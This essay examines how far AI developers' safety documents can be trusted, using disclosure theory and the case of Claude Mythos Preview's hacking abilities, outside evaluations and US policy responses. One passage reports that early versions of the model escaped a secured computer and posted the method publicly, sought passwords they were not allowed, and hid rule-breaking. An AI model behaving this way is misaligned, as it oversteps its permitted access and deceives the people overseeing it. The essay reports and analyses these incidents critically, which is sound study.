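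Readers also often can't tell whether a company has a clear result to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell bad results from inconclusive ones. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and half of all tests are inconclusive. Sellers announce the results for the 40 safe models with clear results. They say nothing about the other 60, of which 20 are dangerous, so silence raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 33%. If every test were conclusive, sellers would stay silent only about dangerous models. Inconclusive tests are common with AI, and GPT-6 Astra's ambiguous refusals are one example.

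AI documents most clearly fail the condition that readers notice what is missing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. Developers failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict standard, and 30% on a lenient standard that gave credit for naming the general area of a change. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

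These figures are somewhat uncertain. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu alone reviewed it, and mixed changes counted as weakenings. The study also covers only frameworks, not system cards. Still, a regulator who doesn't know that a company has dropped a promise can't fault the company for not disclosing it. Companies can fix this by publishing their revisions, as Anthropic has done with a marked-up copy showing every change to its scaling policy since version 2.2. Zhu notes that California requires companies to justify material changes but not to list each one, and argues that listing them would make the changes auditable.

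Even complete disclosure helps only if someone can absorb it. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer has time for only a few facts, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer allows for this but still learns less. Grossman worried about the opposite problem. He thought a broad legal duty to disclose would make companies publish so much, for fear of lawsuits, that buyers could no longer identify the good sellers. Wagner's complaint about the US Environmental Protection Agency is similar. A long system card with a short summary could easily have both faults.

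Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran experiments with a simple version of the game. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of apples get this feedback with every box, but an official who misreads a safety report may not find out for years. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) observes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI companies can choose what to include in voluntary model cards.

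Missing information is also harder to interpret when a product is both useful and dangerous. The apple seller always wants buyers to think there are more apples, so buyers can take a missing label to mean there are few. An AI company may want regulators to believe that its model is safe and customers to believe that it is powerful. Both groups read the same model card, so a regulator who finds no results on hacking can't be sure whether the company was hiding a dangerous ability or a weak one.

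This makes a better case for disclosure laws than for leaving disclosure to companies. Grossman himself thought such laws could help when buyers have no idea what to ask, as with a house that might have any of a thousand defects. A regulator has much the same problem with a new AI model.

### Claims that nobody can check

The theory's predictions are very different when claims can't be checked at all. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender who can say anything without penalty to a receiver, who then makes a decision. They found that the sender reveals only a broad range containing the truth, and that communication improves as the two sides' interests get closer.

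For example, suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal the risk, the company wants them 10 points looser, and each dislikes a miss equally whether the rules are too strict or too loose. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would understate the risk by 10 points, so exact figures aren't credible. The company can credibly report only whether the risk is above or below 70. The regulator then sets strictness at 35 if the report is "below" and at 85 if it is "above". If the risk is exactly 70, the company wants strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either setting, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the two sides wanted levels of strictness more than 25 points apart, even a report of "above" or "below" wouldn't be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing.

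Developers' risk ratings are coarse, with labels such as "low" or "High", though there are many reasons to avoid false precision. Officials therefore shouldn't give much weight to a company's choice between two adjacent labels if they can't see the tests behind it.

Most claims in a system card fall between these two theories, because a company could misrepresent its results, but at some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle case. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver discounts every claim accordingly, which hurts an honest sender. As the penalty for lying grows, senders exaggerate less and their reports come close to the truth.

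This is a good argument for keeping self-reports but deterring false ones. Kartik mentions random audits as one deterrent, and SB 53's ban on materially false statements is another, provided someone can detect them. Courts may also help. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat operator had breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice.

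### What a regulator should believe

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Among 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. If developers flag 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones in their reports, they give 18 correct warnings and 8 false alarms. A flagged model therefore has an 18 in 26 chance of being dangerous, or 69%.

Now suppose the company gains from alarm and flags 40% of safe models. There are still 18 correct warnings but 32 false alarms, so a warning raises the chance of danger only to 36%. The regulator then orders a separate outside test, which detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The chance of danger rises to 82% if that test also flags the model and falls to 11% if it doesn't.

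| Evidence that flags the model | Dangerous models flagged (of 20) | Safe models flagged (of 80) | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate company report | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Alarmist company report | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| Alarmist report plus separate outside test | 14.4 | 3.2 | 82% |
| Alarmist report plus outside test with fully shared errors | 16 | 8 | 67% |

The 82% depends on the outside testers' mistakes being independent of the company's. They might not be if, for example, the testers use the company's test questions or accept its definition of a dangerous answer. In the last row, the outside test is as accurate as before, but it flags only models that the company also flagged. The result is 67%, the same as the outside test would have given without the company's report. If the testers just rerun the company's tests and get the same answers, the regulator's figure stays at 36%.

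The example also partly supports starting with the company's report. A regulator that can't test all 100 models could test the 50 that the alarmist company flags and would miss only 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. A 36% chance of grave harm is enough to justify ordering a test, and perhaps a temporary restriction, before anyone has proof.

### Admissions that hurt the company

A company that wants to reassure people might flag only half of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones. Its warning would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 86%, because it almost never flags a safe one. But when it reports no danger, the chance is still 11%, compared with about 3% for the accurate report. A regulator that tested only the flagged models would miss 10 of the 20 dangerous ones.

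Lawyers have a similar idea, the statement against interest. US courts sometimes admit such statements when they would otherwise exclude them as hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. System cards contain some statements that seem to go against the developers' commercial interests. OpenAI admitted that it had become harder to monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment.

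One objection is that some alarming admissions also serve as marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A competitor has its own reasons to say so, but a warning that a model is extremely good at hacking is also a claim that it is extremely capable. An admission that the company can't control or monitor its model is less useful as marketing. Officials should therefore give more weight to admissions of failure than to warnings about how powerful a model is, and ask in each case what the company would gain if the statement were false.

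Ding models whether a true warning reduces risk. A laboratory that publishes verified evidence of a danger helps defenders fix it, but also reveals to a rival that the laboratory may be ahead. The rival may then speed up, which makes an accident more likely. If the laboratory's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when the fixes reduce the risk by more than the rival's speeding up increases it. Ding concludes that voluntary warnings make everyone safer in this case.

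Outside rewards can break this guarantee. Suppose the fixes cut the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points and the rival's rush adds 3. A laboratory that cared only about avoiding accidents would stay silent, but one that expected enough new business from the publicity would publish, making an accident 1 point more likely. Ding also finds that when warnings provoke rivals, the laboratories furthest ahead withhold them more often, because they have the most to lose if a rival catches up. Officials would then get the least reliable voluntary warnings from the companies whose models they most need to hear about.

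## Whether the documents exaggerate or understate danger

Other critics think AI companies overstate their models' dangers in the warnings they publish, either to advertise the models or to win rules that burden their rivals.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By August 2026 he had left that post, but he repeated the charge on a podcast (Fortune, 2026). In a September interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI: "I think this is becoming a panic." He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had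 set off new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

Security sceptics more often accuse Anthropic of advertising. Their main target is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the general public. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post by a security blogger on flyingpenguin, argues that the threat so far looks like "ALL marketing and no real results", and that the limited release is "regulatory capture dressed up poorly as restraint". Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier: "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." Newport wants readers to "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independent verifies them.

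Sacks's accusation doesn't fit California's SB 53 well, because the law's heaviest duties fall only on large companies, not on the startups he wants to protect, though he may have had other state bills in mind. The advertising charge has more support. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) describes how Anthropic's framing spread alarm well beyond security specialists and raised the company's stature, even as the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. That gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't establish whether the company did, since a true warning can also be profitable.

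Developers also face the opposite charge, that they play down danger so they can release their models. A company that reports a very high risk gives the government a reason to stop it, so the more dangerous a model is, the stronger the company's incentive to reassure people. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff who want to finish a product can sincerely accept weak evidence that it is safe.

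The same document can be accused of both exaggerating and understating danger. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a leap in hacking ability and concluded a few paragraphs later that catastrophic risks "remain low". A company has something to gain if readers believe both claims.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Mythos Preview is a good test of these charges because Anthropic made unusually strong claims about it, and several outsiders then examined those claims. They concern the model's ability to find vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and to exploit them (build an attack that works). A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about.

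On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card and two launch posts that went further than the card. About seven of the card's 244 pages cover cybersecurity. Anthropic called the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" and reported that it could find zero-days with little human help and, in many cases, turn them into working attacks. But as flyingpenguin points out, the card has no count of these zero-days or breakdown of their severity.

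Anthropic's launch post *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software. It said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" across all the major operating systems and web browsers, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. A second launch post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gave technical details from the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own models, and called the model "a watershed moment for security".

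The examples in the launch posts were real but varied in how dangerous they were. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over. Finding it took about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also turned up several dozen other flaws. Carlini and colleagues judged a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg not critical and hard to exploit. A flaw in FreeBSD was much worse because it gave a stranger on the network full control of a server.

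The figure of "thousands" of severe flaws was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues then estimated the total number of severe flaws by assuming the unreviewed reports were equally accurate. They couldn't publish most of the evidence, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and the details would have helped attackers.

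For most findings, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash instead of the document describing the flaw. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and anyone who later receives the document can recompute it. A match proves that Anthropic already had the finding in April, but not that the flaw was serious, so officials at the time had to take the severity of these findings on trust.

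### How the numbers held up

Anthropic released better figures on May 22, in the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical:

- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and at least high in severity.
- 493 (28.1%) were real but less severe than the model had claimed.
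- 165 (9.4%) were not valid findings.

The 89% figure from April and the 62% figure from May measure slightly different things. The earliest reports Anthropic sent for review may also have been the clearest. Still, an official who relied on the April figure would have expected reviewers to confirm far more of the model's severity ratings than they did.

The claim of "thousands" of flaws held up. The model rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical in severity, and Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of them would prove to be so. Its partners reported more than 10,000 flaws in their own software. Some of the exaggeration came from other people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* says Anthropic warned in April of "tens of thousands of bugs", more than the launch posts had claimed.

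Another widely quoted number was 181, the count of working attacks the model built against the Firefox browser. Anthropic had given it 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147, and allowed five attempts at each. The model fully succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72%. However, the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

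Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs. According to flyingpenguin, the success rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed both bugs. The same source concludes that Mythos was then statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model.

This objection seriously weakens the number but does little to undermine the claim that Mythos was better at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available in an earlier version of the experiment, and it built a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos could reliably turn these bugs into attacks, which is new. But its 181 successes mostly repeat two attacks, so they are poor evidence that it could exploit whatever flaw it was given. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the system card, including the follow-up test, so readers of the card had a more accurate picture than readers of the headlines.

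The sceptics' complaint that no partner had confirmed any finding is also out of date. It was true when flyingpenguin wrote, six days after the launch, but by late May Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos, and Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found about 400 high- or critical-severity bugs.

### What the UK government's testers found

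The most independent evidence is in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which designed its own tests.

AISI first gave Mythos capture-the-flag tasks, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

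AISI therefore also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The averages are more informative than the three complete attacks, because 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

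The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computing part rather than the industrial part.

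These findings closely match the system card, where Anthropic reported that unnamed outside testers saw the model take over a simulated corporate network with weak security and fail on an industrial one. Anthropic also repeated the testers' warning about the lack of defences. The launch posts' warnings about economies and national security went beyond what AISI had tested. Whether they are right depends on how well real organisations defend themselves and how quickly they fix flaws, which a test of the model can't establish.

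The results also went out of date quickly. In the April card, Anthropic cited failure on an industrial network, apparently Cooling Tower, as a limit on how much the model had improved. Less than seven weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

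OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the version of Mythos that AISI had tested earlier. So the dangerous ability was real, but it didn't stay unique to Anthropic for long. Anthropic had predicted in April that such capabilities would soon spread.

### Ahead of trend, by how much

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the trend's pace, a model this good would have arrived in about November 2026, but Anthropic had it in April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

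Epoch AI also explains why some sceptics saw no difference between the two models. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks so easy that both models got nearly everything right.

The index is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four tests. Anthropic created one, SCONE-Bench, and says it supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth is AISI's set of simulated networks. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the scores wrong, and the AISI results are consistent with them. But an official who treated Anthropic's card and Epoch AI's index as separate evidence would count some of the same results twice.

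Epoch AI could confirm the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, so the claim of a large advance in exploitation was roughly accurate. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried Anthropic most and was a main reason for the restricted release.

### Whether it was much better at finding flaws

Anthropic's other claim, about finding vulnerabilities, has weaker support. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organisations, most of which had used Mythos. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

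The number of flaws found rose 262%, to 3.6 times as many, but spending rose at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much better the model was. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Organisations might have found as many flaws by searching 3.6 times as hard with the models they already had. Separating the two explanations would require testing an old model and a new one on the same code with the same budget.

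The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was close to a hard test for Mythos. It is among the most heavily audited in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because even a much better tool will find little if earlier tools have already found nearly everything. Mozilla had the opposite experience. It found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, although it may also have searched harder. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws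 are serious.

Even that advantage varied between users. Cloudflare considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Axios reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a rate of about 30% across several models, which fell as the company gave them more information about its products. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, found that Mythos sometimes overstated how much its findings mattered in practice. The May figures on severity are consistent with XBOW's finding.

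### The limits of the AISLE experiment

Many sceptics relied on an experiment by AISLE, an AI security startup. AISLE gave eight cheaper models some of the code in which Mythos had found its best-known flaws. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). On the harder OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the full analysis and another recovered part of it. AISLE concluded that the advantage in AI security "is the system, not the model". It sells such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

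AISLE had given the cheap models the flawed function, often with hints about what to look for, whereas Mythos had started with a whole program and a request to find a vulnerability. AISLE acknowledged that its results were an upper limit on what the cheap models could do unaided, but Newport left this out of his essay, and a reader pointed it out in a comment. Newport also listed a report by the head of Hugging Face as separate evidence, although it described the same experiment.

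The difference matters because most of the work of finding a flaw is searching through sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is flawed. A model that recognises the flaw when shown it, but also flags 10% of sound functions, would produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. A test that shows the model only flawed code can't measure its false alarm rate.

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, ran a comparison closer to Anthropic's conditions. It told several older models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for vulnerabilities in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None found either flaw. This supports Anthropic, but the comparison favours Mythos because Mythos had already found both flaws. A fair test would include flaws that older models found and Mythos missed.

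AISLE also didn't ask the models to build working attacks, so its experiment doesn't test the exploitation claim. Newport separately argues that Mythos was only a steady improvement, since it scored 83% on the CyberGym benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. That is a fair reading, although the failure rate also fell by about half. CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw in advance, so it doesn't measure how good Mythos was at finding new ones.

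For governments, who can use Mythos may matter more than whether it outperforms a cheap model when experts use both. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2026) in April that smaller models might match Mythos, but only with more skill, careful prompting and better tools. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos one evening for an attack and had a working one by morning. If that is typical, many more people could carry out serious attacks. But it is an anecdote from the developer, and several early users told Axios that they got the best results when experts directed the model.

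### Where developers understate danger

If anything, Anthropic's test scores probably understated the model's abilities. The company ran its cybersecurity tests with the model's extended reasoning switched off, though the model could use a tool to think between steps. Outside testers had only an early version, and described their results as a lower limit because the model was still improving when it reached its computing limit. AISI found the same on its networks. A determined attacker could spend more than a tester does, so a model's most dangerous abilities may not appear in its card.

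Judgements about the remaining risk are more worrying, because a developer can use them to justify a release. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely from February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, researchers asked the model to escape from a secured computer. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions searched for passwords they weren't supposed to have, or hid that they had broken a rule.

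Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these earlier versions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the worst behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after the review. The review failed partly because Anthropic's automated tests couldn't imitate long sessions on computers connected to a network. Anthropic adds that the final version behaved much better.

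In this case Anthropic understated the danger internally when it decided to deploy the model, and corrected the record publicly six weeks after staff began using the model. Until then officials had no card to read, and an outside assessor could have noticed the problem only from inside the company.

Anthropic's later statements suggest that it had also been too optimistic about misalignment more generally. In April it rated the overall risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September it had raised its estimate to "low". The September estimate covers different models, so it doesn't prove that the April one was wrong, but the increase followed real incidents that the company's tests had not predicted.

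Some reassuring claims are hard to correct because outsiders can't see the evidence behind them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet automate AI research to the degree that its scaling policy treats as dangerous, but said it was less confident about this than for any earlier model. The most important evidence was its own staff's experience working with the model. Anthropic conceded that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". The staff may well be right, but they work for the company whose plans depend on that conclusion.

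Small errors in the card are another reason to read the outside testers' own reports. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary of Eleos AI Research's assessment of the model's welfare because the summary didn't reflect the group's latest report. It also removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos. Neither mistake concerned hacking, and Anthropic listed both corrections openly.

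### Late, thin and missing cards

Readers can dispute a model card only after it is published. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and published the model card about three weeks later. Critics complained that the first version of the card was short and left out results under Google's own safety framework. The warning about cyberattacks that California's advisers later quoted therefore reached the public weeks after the model did.

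OpenAI has also published safety documents late. It launched its "deep research" tool at the start of February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. That judgement may have been reasonable, but only OpenAI was in a position to make it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

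The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, suggests that developers' disclosures have become less complete. It scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, including training data, risks and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some questions and added companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a company could score well while being wrong about its model's dangers.

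Complete cards can still mislead when companies score their tests differently. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI counts a model as successful on its simulated networks if it finishes in any of 16 attempts. Anthropic usually reports the success rate of a single attempt. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10% by Anthropic's method but have an 81% chance of passing by OpenAI's. OpenAI's method makes a model look more dangerous, and is arguably better for judging risk, since an attacker can keep trying. But an official who compared the two cards without reading the methods could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

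Missing cards also distort comparisons between companies. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from its own documents, including the two-bug problem in the Firefox test and the incidents during internal use. A company that publishes nothing gives its critics no such material. If critics attack flawed cards more than missing ones, companies will have a reason to stop publishing cards.

### Which way each kind of claim errs

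Developers' documents do not lean consistently towards alarm or reassurance. The direction of the error depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Likely error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on fixed tests | Too low | More computing power and a newer version produced better results at AISI |
| Severity of flaws found in real software | Too high | Reviewers confirmed 62% of the high or critical ratings, according to Anthropic |
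| Advance in exploiting flaws | Roughly right | Epoch AI puts Mythos about 7 months ahead of trend |
| Advance in finding flaws | Probably too high | Spending rose along with the count, and the curl result was modest |
| Harm to well-defended targets | Unknown | AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders |
| Risk that remains after safeguards | Probably too low | Severe incidents followed Anthropic's internal review, and it later raised its estimate |

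Sacks and the security sceptics are right that Anthropic's launch posts encouraged more alarm than the evidence available in April supported, but wrong that the threat was only marketing, since a government laboratory measured a real advance. Critics who fear that the documents falsely reassure readers have the better case on remaining risk, though their evidence comes mainly from one company that was unusually open about its mistakes.

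Hacking is also the easiest of these dangers to check, because anyone with the software can run an attack and see whether it works. In the same card, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. Nobody can safely try that out, so if the judgment is wrong, officials are much less likely to learn so from an outside test.

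## What governments did about Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Few governments waited for an outside test before acting on Claude Mythos. The US Treasury met the heads of several of the country's largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model, and within about ten days the model was the main topic at a meeting of the world's finance ministers. To judge whether Anthropic caused this, we need to know what officials had seen at each point. They could have learned about the model from at least four sources: what Anthropic published, what it told them privately, their own access to the model, and the news.

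### April: meetings before tests

The American response began before Anthropic had published anything. About a week before the Mythos announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* traces Vance's warning to Mythos and reports that Vance, who had championed AI deregulation, became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on the model.

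Anthropic published its system card and launch posts on Tuesday, April 7. The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to make sure banks knew about Mythos and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that officials arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the bankers were already in Washington for a trade group's event. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

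The system card can't have caused this meeting, since a few hours is too little time to read 244 pages and assemble five bank chiefs. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, calls the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The firm seems to infer this from the dates, and "undoubtedly" is too strong, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. Anthropic's account probably prompted the meeting through private briefings that left no public record.

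Other countries had less information. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. By then the American meeting was in the news, so Canadian officials could worry about both Anthropic's warning and the US Treasury's reaction to it. If Bessent was acting on Anthropic's word, the two weren't independent evidence.

About a week after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests confirming that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks. The results came out too late to explain the American or Canadian meetings. British officials may have known more than the public did, since the institute must have had the model before publishing. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also reports that briefings to the US and UK governments accompanied the launch.

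That same week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund. Until just over a week earlier, most had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the discussions, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. This is the clearest evidence that Mythos changed an agenda, because we know what the officials had planned to discuss beforehand. Their perception of the threat may have changed less. François-Louis Michaud, the head of the European Banking Authority, pointed out that European regulators had been working on cyberattacks against banks for years.

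Most of the European regulators had not been able to test the model, and some complained that they had not been kept informed. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to spend weeks asking Anthropic for access. A senior European banker told the newspaper, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious." Chief executives of large American banks, meanwhile, confirmed that they were already working with Mythos.

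European officials took the warning seriously anyway. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said global regulators would have to assess the threat quickly. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company and said there was no framework for governing such models. They were responding mainly to other people's accounts of Mythos, though Bailey may have had better information through the British institute.

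By early May, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. From then on, at least one US agency could judge the model from its own use instead of relying only on Anthropic's account, so we can't attribute all of the US government's later fears to Anthropic's documents.

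### From "FDA for AI" to a voluntary order

In early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new AI models before release, an idea from President Biden's term that Trump's officials had mocked. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos. The Week's *AI* lists Mythos as the first of three causes. Hassett publicly compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval process for medicines.

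*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes two camps inside the administration. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Bessent saw Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised the president, saw it as a competitive asset to protect from regulators. He argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies. Sacks accepted that the danger was real but still opposed regulation, so a developer that convinces officials of a threat may not convince them to regulate it.

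The two sides settled on an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned the president that morning. Görgen, drawing on the Washington Post, adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

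The AI executive order Trump signed on June 2 was slightly less strict than the cancelled version. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the cancelled version as stricter. Politico published a leaked draft the day after the cancellation, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) both call the two versions nearly identical.

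| | Ideas under discussion in early May | Draft cancelled on May 21 | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government review before release | Possibly compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Early access for the government | Not settled | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Licensing of new models | Hassett's comparison with drug approval | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |

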